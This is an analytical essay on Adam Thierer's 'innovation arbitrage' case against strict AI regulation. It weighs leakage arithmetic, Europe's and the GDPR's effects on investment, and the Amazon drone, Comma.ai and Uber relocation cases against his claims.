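# Global innovation arbitrage: Adam Thierer's argument against strict AI regulation

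## What is global innovation arbitrage, and where did the argument come from?

Innovation arbitrage is the movement of ideas, innovations or operations to jurisdictions whose laws are more hospitable to entrepreneurs. It is called global innovation arbitrage when the move crosses a national border. The name comes from finance, where arbitrage means profiting from a difference in price between two markets; here the difference is in the rules. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer uses the idea to argue against strict technology regulation in general, on the grounds that a country that regulates a new technology strictly mostly drives it elsewhere. He first made this argument about technologies such as drones and now makes it about AI.

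Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulatory barriers to innovation. Before 2022, he spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. According to R Street's *Adam Thierer* page, he has covered digital policy since 1991 and previously worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, among other organizations.

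### Permission and precaution

The arbitrage argument rests on a distinction Thierer draws throughout his work between permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016, expanded from a 2014 edition), he describes the first as a policy of letting people develop and deploy new technologies and business models without officials' approval. Society deals with problems as they appear, unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm. The precautionary principle, as Thierer uses the term, is the belief that the law should restrict an innovation until its developers prove that it will not harm people or cultural norms and traditions.

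That is a severe version of precaution. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects, so even a system of prior approval need not demand proof of zero harm. Thierer's permissionless innovation is also less absolute than its name suggests. He calls it an "aspirational goal" and says that whoever wants controls in advance should have to justify them with a benefit-cost analysis. He accepts precaution where the threatened harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and cites limits on owning uranium and bazookas as examples. Much of the dispute over AI concerns harms that would be catastrophic but are distant or uncertain, and so meet only some of those conditions.

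### From Andreessen's article to Thierer's definition

The arbitrage idea came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2014 he published an article in Politico, which his firm reposted as *What It Will Take to Create the Next Great Silicon Valleys, Plural* (2014). Governments had long tried to copy Silicon Valley with technology parks, university labs and incentives, mostly without success. Andreessen proposed that each region instead pick one field and remove the legal barriers to it. A country that fully legalized cryptocurrencies might become a Bitcoin Valley, and Detroit might become a Drone Valley. Entrepreneurs could then take advantage of the differences between places that restrict an activity and places that allow or encourage it, which he called "a sort of 'global arbitrage' around permissionless innovation."

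Andreessen acknowledged that rich regions might "regulate away" their own risks at the expense of poorer ones, which would be tempted to accept whatever the rich regions had restricted. He thought poor countries would still benefit on balance as long as the innovations were not life-threatening, and he judged that many of the restricted ones were not.

The economics writer Noah Smith was pessimistic about the plan. That same month, in Noahpinion's *Single-industry clusters and deregulation* (2014), he wrote that economists who study industrial clusters still do not know whether companies follow talent or talent follows companies. If companies follow talent, lighter regulation in Detroit would attract few of them.

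Thierer took up Andreessen's phrase in December 2014 on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog "dedicated to keeping politicians' hands off the 'net." He used it to warn a country that stood to lose an industry, whereas Andreessen had been advising places that wanted to attract one. Capital "moves like quicksilver," he wrote, and innovators "can, and increasingly will, move" to countries and continents with friendlier law. He cited Amazon's warning that it would take more drone research abroad, and a British minister's boast that the UK was embracing business models that other countries were closing down. He saw the same potential for arbitrage in robotics, medical devices, wearable technology and Bitcoin. Most of this evidence was of companies threatening to leave and governments inviting them, with few examples of companies that had left. In a section of the 2016 book, Thierer added driverless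 cars and genetic testing, and noted that cities, counties and states compete in the same way as countries.

In *Innovation Arbitrage, Technological Civil Disobedience & Spontaneous Deregulation*, a December 2016 essay on the same blog, Thierer again defined arbitrage as innovators moving to more hospitable jurisdictions, and linked it to two other trends. Technological civil disobedience is the refusal of innovators or consumers to obey rules on technology that they find offensive, confusing, expensive or irrelevant. Spontaneous private deregulation happens when fast technical change, along with the threat of arbitrage and disobedience, leaves a law with little effect even though nobody has repealed it. His example was Comma.ai, a start-up whose founder answered a regulator's letter by hinting at a move to China and later gave his driving software away.

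Thierer attributed these trends to the "pacing problem," the gap between the speed of technical change and the speed of lawmaking. He expected officials to rely increasingly on "soft law," meaning codes of conduct, voluntary standards and guidance without the force of statute. But he asked how anyone would enforce such arrangements and how accountable they would be.

Thierer has used the same wording since July 2018, when he published *Evasive Entrepreneurialism and Technological Civil Disobedience*, a list of definitions for his next book. It defines innovation arbitrage as the "movement of ideas, innovations, or operations" to places with more hospitable law, or "jurisdictional shopping" for short. In his 2014 and 2016 descriptions, the innovator moved. Under the 2018 definition, a company can keep its headquarters and staff in California, run one trial in Australia, and still count as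 a case. Arbitrage in this broader sense is easier to find, but the home country typically loses less from each case.

Thierer sometimes used the term even more loosely. In September 2018 he quoted his definition in a Technology Liberation Front post about an Economist article on start-ups leaving Silicon Valley, and called the trend "the power of innovation arbitrage at work." The passage he reproduced attributes the trend to wider access to capital and better tools for remote work. It does not mention regulation, so a shift of that kind is not evidence about the effect of strict rules.

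### Exit, voice and the threat of leaving

Thierer's account of why arbitrage matters politically comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a firm, organization or state that performs badly by appealing to those in charge to change things, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. He argued that the two affect each other, and that complaints work better when those in charge understand that the complainers could leave, even if nobody says so.

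In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020), Thierer treats innovation as a mild kind of exit, well short of revolution. People who build or adopt a new technology step partly outside the existing rules, which gives them leverage over the officials who wrote them. Arbitrage adds to this leverage by making enforcement harder. If officials respond by tightening the rules, he expects a "compliance paradox," in which stricter rules produce more evasion.

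Thierer's argument can work even if nobody leaves. In the 2016 essay, he wrote that when innovators "even hint" that they might leave the country, the hint can influence policy, adding, "Or at least it should." He admitted that the founder of Comma.ai might be bluffing. Thierer was both predicting how officials would respond and advising them to respond that way, and the advice is harder to accept. If hints are enough to change policy, every company has a reason to hint, including those that would never leave. An official who gives way each time will drop rules that would have driven nobody out. The weight a threat deserves depends on how often companies in that position actually move.

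Thierer tells his fullest success story in *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, a 2020 Cato Unbound essay written for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. By his account, economists had argued for decades for looser taxi and hotel regulation, with little success. Uber and Airbnb then entered without waiting for approval, won customers, and bargained with regulators from a stronger position. Thierer calls this "the threat of exit," but the companies evaded the rules while staying in the cities. The episode is good evidence that evasion can change the law, but it does little to show that capital leaves places with strict rules.

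In the same exchange, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objected that no technology adequately replaces the power to move physically to another jurisdiction. Thierer agreed in his reply, *Giving Meaning to Voice and Exit* (Cato Unbound, 2020), and granted that people do not always have perfect exit options. He claimed only that the threat of evasion and jurisdiction shopping makes possible "a bit more freedom at the margin."

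### The argument in steps

With the politics set aside, the economic argument runs as follows:

1. Rules on the same technology differ from one jurisdiction to another.
2. Innovators and investors can move, or can shift part of their work, at a cost they are able to bear.
3. A stricter rule at home raises what they gain by moving.
4. Some activity therefore leaves for places with lighter rules.

Hardly anyone disputes that rules differ from place to place, so the argument depends more on whether companies will move. A company moves only if it gains more from lighter rules than it loses in staff, customers, suppliers and nearby investors, and it gains only to the extent that moving frees it from the rule. This reasoning establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. The size matters because Thierer draws two conclusions that require different amounts of movement.

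One conclusion is that a strict jurisdiction loses jobs, investment and technical leadership. This was the point of the 2014 post, and in the 2016 book Thierer supports it with Senator Cory Booker's complaint at a 2015 hearing that American technology was "going other places." The other conclusion is that a strict rule is futile if the activity continues elsewhere, because the rule then does not prevent the harm that justified it. Thierer comes close to this in the 2016 essay, where he predicts that governments will find emerging technologies "harder than ever to effectively control" by traditional means. Part of his case for futility is about evasion at home. The part that depends on activity moving abroad can be quantified.

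### How much has to leak

When a rule suppresses an activity at home, the leakage rate is the share of that activity that reappears in other jurisdictions. The measure comes from climate policy. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries.

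Suppose a rule cuts some risky activity at home from 100 units to 60, and 10 units reappear abroad. Leakage is 10 divided by 40, or 25%, and the world total falls by 30. The loss conclusion holds, since the home country has 40 fewer units and its rivals have 10 more. The home country would lose those 40 units even without leakage, but leakage means that its rivals gain some of them. The futility conclusion does not hold, because three quarters of the activity cut at home did not reappear abroad. Leakage would have to reach 100% for the rule to leave the world total unchanged.

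The bar for futility is lower if the activity is more dangerous where it lands, perhaps because nobody supervises it there. Let each unit abroad do *k* times the harm of a unit at home, and let the harm cross borders freely, as the damage from a computer virus does. If the rule removes *R* units at home and the leakage rate is *L*, then

change in world harm = *R* × (*kL* − 1).

This is positive, and the rule backfires, when *L* exceeds 1/*k*. If *k* is 2, the threshold is 50%. The table applies this to the same cut of 40 units, counting one unit of harm for each unit of activity at home.

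| Leakage rate | Units reappearing abroad | Change in world activity | Change in world harm, if *k* = 2 and harm crosses borders | Change in harm to the home population, if harm stays local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| 25% | 10 | −30 | −20 | −40 |
| 50% | 20 | −20 | 0 | −40 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | +40 | −40 |

The last column counts against the futility conclusion. If harm stays where the activity is, the rule fully protects the home population even when all the activity it suppresses moves abroad. A driverless car that crashes in another country injures nobody at home. People elsewhere bear the risk instead, which is the outcome Andreessen worried about for poorer countries. His worry is about fairness, and the rule still does what voters at home wanted.

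Climate research gives some idea of leakage rates in practice, though for steel and cement rather than start-ups. Two modeling studies that the IPCC reviewed put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, at about 11%. A third, which assumed increasing returns to scale and interchangeable products, produced rates between 25% and 130%; above 100%, the policy raises world emissions. A more recent OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, and rates were much higher for small open economies and for basic metals. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, found that rates are typically lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions, which suggests that a country regulating alone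 is more exposed to arbitrage than a group acting together.

Thierer's supporters could fairly reply that software moves more easily than cement. Transport costs and local market conditions are among the reasons the IPCC reports for expecting little carbon leakage, and code costs almost nothing to transport. That is a good reason to expect higher leakage rates for digital technology, but to reach the 50% threshold in the illustration, they would have to be more than three times the OECD average.

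## How does Thierer apply it to AI, and does Europe's record support him?

Thierer has argued against strict AI regulation since at least 2017, but his case seldom depends on companies moving work to friendlier jurisdictions. More often he argues that rivals, above all China, will overtake a country that holds back its own developers. The two claims need different evidence, because a rival can overtake the United States even if no American company moves work abroad. His main evidence that strict rules do damage is Europe, which has produced few large technology companies. Thierer largely blames regulation for this, but his critics mostly blame other factors.

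### The 2017 case against an AI agency

In the mid-2010s several legal scholars called for a US federal body for AI. Their proposals included a Federal Robotics Commission and an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, and some would have required developers to submit their systems for certification. Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, opposed both a new agency and a certification requirement.

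They argued that regulators have to guess which uses of a new technology are dangerous, and so tend to forbid too much. Developers learn to make a technology safe partly by making mistakes with it, and requiring prior approval limits that learning. Delay also harms people. An earlier Mercatus filing projected that if regulation slowed the deployment of driverless cars by 5%, 15,500 more people would die on the roads over 31 years. They also doubted that one set of rules could suit a category that ranged from spam filters to surgical robots. They preferred existing law and industry codes of conduct, with committees to coordinate the groups involved.

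All these objections would apply even if no company could leave the country. Relocation comes up only in the conclusion, where Thierer and colleagues quote a Stanford panel's warning against regulation that "stifles innovation, or relocates it to other jurisdictions." They agree with the panel but offer no evidence that AI developers had moved.

The objection about breadth has weakened the most. The paper expected most AI to remain "weak and highly specialized" over the next few decades, and requiring a license for all of it would indeed have been absurd. But a license today could cover only the few most capable general-purpose systems, usually called frontier models, and exempt specialized tools such as spam filters. The point about learning from mistakes still applies to frontier models, as long as people can recover from the mistakes.

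### Why he expects pauses and treaties to fail

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thierer (2023) replied in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that pauses and global regulators were unwise and unlikely to work.

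Part of his reasoning is that rival countries would not join. Governments were already funding more AI. US agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in fiscal year 2022, about three times the 2018 figure, and Britain had just announced £900 million for computing facilities. He also saw little encouragement in the history of arms control. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but then secretly developed them on a massive scale.

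He also thinks code is much harder to contain than weapons. Uranium is scarce, difficult to handle and useful for few things, whereas data and computing power are widely available and have many legitimate uses. A regulator trying to catch every dangerous project would have to monitor an enormous amount of harmless research, and Thierer considers worldwide surveillance of that kind a serious danger in itself.

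Thierer writes that as innovation arbitrage gets easier, governments will struggle to control some technologies with both civilian and military uses, because developers will take their work to more welcoming places. He makes a similar point about American export controls, citing a trade lawyer's remark that it might be "easier for people to just do this stuff in Europe." In that example the United States is the strict jurisdiction and Europe is the haven, though elsewhere in his work Europe is the place innovators should want to avoid. The two views don't contradict each other, because arbitrage depends on the particular rule, but this also makes "Europe" a poor shorthand for strict regulation.

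The study makes a good case against expecting every country to comply with a treaty. It is less convincing when it argues that treaties are futile, because a treaty that some countries ignore can still reduce the total danger. By Thierer's account, the number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. He answers that nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to international agreements and how much to the weapons' extreme cost, and that cost will not limit software in the same way. That reply works better for small AI systems than for frontier models, whose training requires large concentrations of expensive chips.

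### From relocation to the race with China

By 2025 China had become central to his case. In May Thierer told a House subcommittee that European regulation and state laws (through what he calls the Sacramento effect) were squeezing American developers and would undercut the country's efforts to stay ahead of China. He asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules. The moratorium failed that summer, and in September Thierer (2025) asked a second subcommittee to preempt state regulation of frontier models instead. He warned both panels against importing European policy, but he did not argue in either statement that American companies would move abroad.

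His 2026 writing on federal bills follows the same line. In June he and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would put a 50% tax on large AI and computing firms and pay the proceeds into a public fund. Their first charge, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), is that the bill would "hand China the lead," rather than that companies would relocate to avoid the tax. The tax would fall on gross receipts, and the leading labs were losing money or barely profitable, so it would take cash they need to reinvest while cheaper Chinese models compete for their customers.

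In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill stricter than licensing. It would pause AI development for an indeterminate period and create a cabinet-level department to monitor and control it, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Thierer and Thielman responded in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill would do extreme damage to innovation, competitiveness, national security and free speech. They also pointed out that it tells the administration to seek international agreements on AI safety, possibly with restrictions on countries that don't join. Such agreements are the obvious remedy for arbitrage because they reduce the number of places developers could move to. Thierer's objection would have to be that they cannot succeed, as he argued in 2023.

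Thierer also has an argument against official control that does not depend on foreign countries. An agency that can refuse permission to release a model can refuse it to companies the government dislikes. In June 2026 he criticized the Trump administration's treatment of the AI company Anthropic. He said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority appeared to have become "taking down Anthropic," and he worried about what happens to "politically unfavored actors."

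The claim about China fits poorly with the arbitrage argument. The leakage rate measures only the foreign activity that a rule at home causes. If Chinese labs would build the same systems whatever Congress did, American restrictions would cause no leakage, and world activity would fall by the full amount of the American cut, though the United States would still lose ground relative to China. Thierer could therefore be right about the race with China even if leakage were zero, and Chinese progress is not evidence that innovators flee strict rules. China is also not an obvious haven for them, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for many services offered to the public.

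For someone who cares mainly about safety, the race matters if it changes how dangerous the leading systems are. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous if Chinese developers took fewer precautions, or if their government used the technology against other countries. These claims about China's conduct need their own evidence.

### What his exception for catastrophic risk leaves

Thierer has always allowed for some precaution. In the 2023 study, he considers "killer robots," meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. He writes that everyone would agree that the risks are tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, and that "some degree of precautionary principle-based regulation may be required."

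He does not extend this concession to frontier AI. He argues that drones and robots are physical objects that governments can track, while controlling artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) would mean controlling computing power and code. This difference affects how easy the technologies are to regulate, but it does not show that frontier AI is less dangerous.

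The wording of his general test for precaution also became looser. In 2017 Thierer and colleagues allowed for regulation when a harm met every condition listed in his 2016 book, including high probability and immediacy. The 2023 study joins the same conditions with "or", so that one is enough, and adds direct threats to life and limb. Thierer may have meant nothing by the change, but it matters for frontier AI because the risk of losing control of a very capable system arguably passes the 2023 test. It fails the 2017 test because its probability is disputed.

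If the risk does qualify, Thierer's remaining argument is that a national rule would not work, and the arithmetic of leakage partly supports him. Unlike a driverless car, an AI system that escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon could hurt people in any country. Leakage therefore matters most for the risks that best justify precaution. But whether a rule would backfire depends on the leakage rate and on how much more dangerous the work would be abroad, and Thierer has not estimated either.

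Thierer's position on frontier models is milder than his rhetoric about Europe suggests. In his September 2025 testimony, he wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of these models. He said Congress could give them more authority and funding, and could consider transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. He disagrees with supporters of licensing about whether developers should have to wait for permission.

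### Europe as the chief exhibit

Thierer's evidence that strict regulation ruins a technology sector comes mostly from Europe. In 2017, he and his colleagues reported that none of the top 20 internet companies in 2015 was from the EU, while 11 were American and the other nine were in China, Japan and South Korea. They attributed this partly to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which restricted the collection and use of personal data. They argued that the directive made it harder for European start-ups to raise venture capital and held back the targeted advertising that made Google and Facebook rich. The United States, meanwhile, told companies in the 1990s that it would regulate the internet lightly.

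By 2025 Thierer was using stronger language. He told Congress in May that Europe had "decimated" its digital technology sector with over-regulation, and in September he said the evidence showed that the European approach had "devastated" its digital economy. For the September claim he cited two Wall Street Journal articles, one headlined "Europe Regulates Its Way to Last Place" and the other about Europe's small share of the industry. Europe's small share does not by itself show that regulation is the cause.

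The 2017 paper is more careful, reporting a "growing consensus" that much of the gap between Europe and the United States is "fundamentally cultural" because Americans, particularly in Silicon Valley, tolerate risk and failure, while Europeans tend to avoid them. Thierer and colleagues reply that many European policies also discourage risk-taking. Culture and law probably reinforce each other, but if culture accounts for much of the gap, a country with American attitudes could adopt some European rules and lose much less than Europe has.

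The 2015 ranking also predates the EU's current privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Neither law can explain a gap that was already wide in 2015. Thierer's best reply is that the EU's strict 1995 directive came before Google and Facebook existed. That makes his explanation possible, but the directive would have to explain much of the gap.

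### Bradford's reply and Draghi's middle position

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect," gives the fullest reply in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that strict digital regulation is not what holds Europe back, and points to four other causes:

- **Fragmentation.** A European start-up that wants to grow has to deal with many languages and national legal systems, while an American one begins with a large and fairly uniform market.
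- **Capital markets.** European companies rely more on banks, which are reluctant to lend to risky ventures, and have less venture capital to draw on.
- **Insolvency law.** Bankruptcy is harsher on failed founders in much of Europe, which discourages people from starting risky companies.
- **Immigration.** The United States has been better at attracting talented foreigners, who founded or helped to found many of its leading technology companies.

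Bradford and Thierer disagree most directly about why European start-ups lack capital. The 2017 paper lists "ample investment capital" among Europe's strengths and suggests that regulation kept it away from start-ups. Bradford blames the capital markets themselves. If she is right, repealing privacy law would do little to help founders find large investors.

Some of her causes also help Thierer, because they are partly legal: insolvency law is one, and another is a fragmented market, which results in part from too many different rules. Europe's fragmentation is good evidence for his proposal that Congress replace a patchwork of state AI laws with one national policy. However, it supports a uniform rule, which could still be strict.

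Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, takes a position between them. According to his report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), 147 "unicorns", or start-ups that reached a value of more than $1 billion, were founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021. Forty of them, or 27%, moved their headquarters abroad, the great majority to the United States. These figures are evidence that companies actually moved, which the arbitrage argument often lacks.

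Draghi's explanation includes both regulation and finance. He says inconsistent and restrictive rules hinder European companies as they try to grow, so many founders seek American venture capital and expand in the American market instead. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. Draghi also criticizes the EU's precautionary approach to technology law, including the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with a lot of computing power.

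Thierer can fairly cite Draghi as evidence that regulation is part of the problem. But the 27% includes companies that left for money or customers and would have left under any privacy law, and it omits those that regulation stopped from being founded or from becoming unicorns, so it doesn't measure how many companies Europe lost to regulation. Europe also loses less than the count implies when a company moves its headquarters to Delaware or California but keeps its engineers in Berlin.

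### What happened to investment after the GDPR

The best causal evidence comes from *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. They compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018, using the American change to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law, a method known as difference-in-differences. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

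These effects are large and much better evidence for Thierer than a ranking of internet companies. They also answer the strongest version of Bradford's case, since Europe's insolvency law and immigration policy did not change in May 2018. But the paper appeared only six months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. The estimate also assumes that European and American investment would otherwise have followed parallel paths. If American investment boomed in 2018 for unrelated reasons, part of the measured drop would not be due to privacy law.

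The study also cannot show how much of the missing investment moved elsewhere. Suppose that European ventures would have raised 100 units and American ones 500, and that the law reduces the European total by 20. If investors keep that money, European investment falls by 20% and American investment does not change, a difference of 20 percentage points. If they put all of it into American ventures, American investment rises by 4% and the difference is 24 points. The results would therefore look similar whether all of the missing investment moved or none of it did.

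Other research offers weak evidence on both sides. In a follow-up paper, *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (2020), Jia, Jin and Wagman found a larger drop in investment where the lead investor and the start-up were in different countries. That suggests a pullback by foreign investors, who could easily have invested elsewhere. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half, but apps that were never launched are not evidence of a move to another country.

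Europe is hurt whether investment moves abroad or disappears, and either loss supports Thierer's view that strict rules do harm. Only investment that moved supports the more specific claim that regulation drives innovation elsewhere. The two losses also call for different responses in AI policy. A country can protect itself against investment moving by persuading others to adopt similar rules, but this will not bring back investment that has disappeared. In that case, the country has to decide whether the protection its rules provide is worth the lost investment.

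The AI Act should eventually provide a closer test of Thierer's argument, but its duties take effect in stages, and it was adopted during a worldwide boom in AI investment. European AI funding could rise after the Act and still be lower than it would have been without it. A convincing study would compare European start-ups that the Act burdens heavily, such as those selling AI for hiring, with similar ones that it barely affects, and trace where the founders and investors of the heavily burdened start-ups went.

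## Do innovators and capital move when rules tighten?

Some innovators move when rules tighten, but they often move only part of their work, and not always permanently. Thierer's best-known examples are now about ten years old, so we can check what the companies did after they complained. Amazon took drone research abroad, then built most of its drone delivery business in the United States. Comma.ai, whose founder hinted at a move to China, stayed in California. Uber is the clearest case of a company that left, but it moved only to Arizona.

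### Amazon's drones left and came back

In July 2014 Amazon asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to test delivery drones outdoors near Seattle. By December the FAA had not granted it, and Amazon warned that it could move its drone tests abroad. Thierer cited this warning in his first post on arbitrage. According to Reuters' *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014), the company had already begun outdoor tests in other countries but said it preferred to keep the work in the United States.

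Amazon did take its drone testing abroad. It set up a test site in Canada while it waited for the FAA, as Lee reported for PBS NewsHour, and when the agency approved a prototype in March 2015, the company said the design was already obsolete. In written answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2015), an Amazon executive acknowledged that the United States was catching up on permission to test but said it still lagged in planning for automated flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which a delivery service needs. Britain allowed Amazon to test such flights in 2016, when the FAA did not, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Amazon is taking its experimental delivery drones to Britain*. That December, a drone made Amazon's first delivery to a customer, near Cambridge, 13 minutes after the order.

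Up to this point, the case fits Thierer's argument very well. Amazon named the rule it objected to, said it would rather stay, and moved research to countries that allowed it. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman cites the episode in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) and writes that other jurisdictions had "the first-mover advantage" by the time Congress told the FAA in 2018 to regulate drones more permissively.

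Britain's advantage did not last. In 2021 Amazon cut more than 100 jobs from its UK drone operation, even though British regulators had fast-tracked its test approvals (DroneDJ, 2021). Employees quoted in City AM's *Over 100 Amazon Prime Air staff let go* described problems that a friendly regulator could not fix, including "organised chaos" and managers who knew little about the projects.

The delivery business grew in the United States instead. Amazon got an FAA certificate to operate as an airline in 2020, and later got permission to fly beyond the operator's line of sight. By August 2026 it was delivering from 11 American sites and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026). Its only foreign service was in Darlington, in northern England, where it could make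 at most 100 deliveries a day, according to *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026). The British regulator has since granted a broader authorization that extends the service to about 8,000 customers, according to *Amazon Prime Air secures world's first SAIL 4 approval in the UK* (The STAT Trade Times, 2026).

Thierer could say that the United States got the business back by loosening its rules, as he had urged. Looser rules are probably part of the explanation, along with the size of Amazon's home market. But American drone delivery is still far from permissionless. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains that an operator must pass a five-phase certification and obtain airspace authorization before it begins. Amazon has built its largest drone business under a form of licensing. In 2014 it complained mainly that the FAA was slow to give permission,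 and a country can speed up approvals while still requiring them.

### Comma.ai stayed in California

George Hotz, the founder of Comma.ai, planned to sell a $999 kit called the Comma One that would let ordinary cars partly drive themselves. In October 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, urged him to delay it until he could ensure it was safe. He cancelled the product on Twitter and added, "Hello from Shenzhen, China." A month later he released the software for free. Thierer's 2016 essay, published on the Technology Liberation Front, quotes Hotz's reasoning that NHTSA regulates "physical products that are sold" and not open-source software.

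The company stayed in the United States and now designs and manufactures its driver-assistance devices in San Diego. The current model, the comma four, also costs $999. It works with more than 300 car models, steering and controlling speed while the driver watches the road.

In September 2026, NHTSA turned its attention to Comma again, opening an investigation into an estimated 30,000 of its devices and the software they run after five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. Three people died in two of the crashes, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). The agency has not established that the software was at fault, and Comma reported that the device in one of the fatal crashes appeared to be running third-party software.

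Comma.ai therefore evaded regulators without leaving the country. The case supports Thierer's view that regulators struggle to stop a determined developer, since almost ten years passed between the letter and the investigation. But it doesn't support his advice that officials should take seriously any hints that a company might leave. NHTSA would have gained nothing by withdrawing its letter to keep Comma in the country, because the company stayed anyway.

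### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required. It argued that the law did not apply to cars with a safety driver behind the wheel. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber sent them to Arizona by truck. They needed no special permit there (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). In a statement quoted by Automotive Fleet, Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads."

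The timing makes regulation the obvious cause, although Fortune (2016) pointed out that Uber already had operations in Arizona and might have been planning tests there. For those 16 cars, the leakage rate was close to 100%. For California as a whole it was much lower, because other companies, including Google, had permits and kept testing in the state. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 and put cars back on San Francisco's streets, less than three months after the rule had driven it out.

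On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the immediate cause was the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and that Uber's lax safety program contributed, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019). The board also listed Arizona's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" as a contributing factor.

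Ducey suspended Uber's tests about a week later, and the company closed its Arizona program that May. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh late that year. Uber let its California permit lapse after the crash, but in April 2018 the state began accepting applications to test cars with nobody behind the wheel. That October it gave the first such permit to Waymo, Google's sister company. By 2019, Pollman writes, Arizona and California had attracted most of the companies developing driverless cars.

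Thierer's supporters can cite Uber's exit from California, where it moved its entire test fleet out in one day rather than get a permit that was not especially demanding. His critics can reply that the tests put Arizona's pedestrians in danger. But California's rule should not be blamed for Herzberg's death, and a permit would not necessarily have saved her. Uber was by then testing in both states, and a distracted safety driver could have killed someone in either.

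The longer record fits the arbitrage argument poorly, because California kept requiring permits and remained one of the industry's two main centers. Uber's move was also much easier than the international moves Thierer warns about, since the company stayed in the same country, with the same currency and immigration law.

### Measuring movement directly

These cases are well known because the companies complained loudly, so they cannot show how often innovators move in general. To measure that, researchers need to follow a whole group of innovators, including those who stay.

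In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), the economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson measured how state taxes affect where top scientists move. American patents list where inventors live, so they could track "star scientists," those in the top 5% by number of patents, from the late 1970s to 2010 and compare the flow between pairs of states as tax differences changed. If scientists could keep 1% more of their income in one state relative to another, the flow toward it rose by about 1.8% in the long run. Corporate taxes had an effect of similar size.

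This is good evidence that innovators respond to policy, which supports Thierer's argument. But the 1.8% is a change in the number of scientists who move, and most do not move in a given year. A tax also takes a known share of income from everyone who stays, whereas the cost of a safety rule depends on what a person works on and how the government enforces it.

Whether researchers move also depends on the kind of rule. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research. A scientist who lost federal support could look for another funder, perhaps in another state, without leaving the country. Under a national ban, that scientist could lawfully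 have continued the research only by emigrating.

A ban therefore gives people a stronger reason to leave than a funding limit does. AI licensing falls between the two, since a developer may do the work once the regulator agrees. How strongly licensing pushes developers to leave depends on how long approval takes and how often the regulator refuses, as Amazon's wait for the FAA suggests. Withholding public money would matter much less to the leading AI companies, which rely mostly on private capital.

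### Why threats are easier than moves

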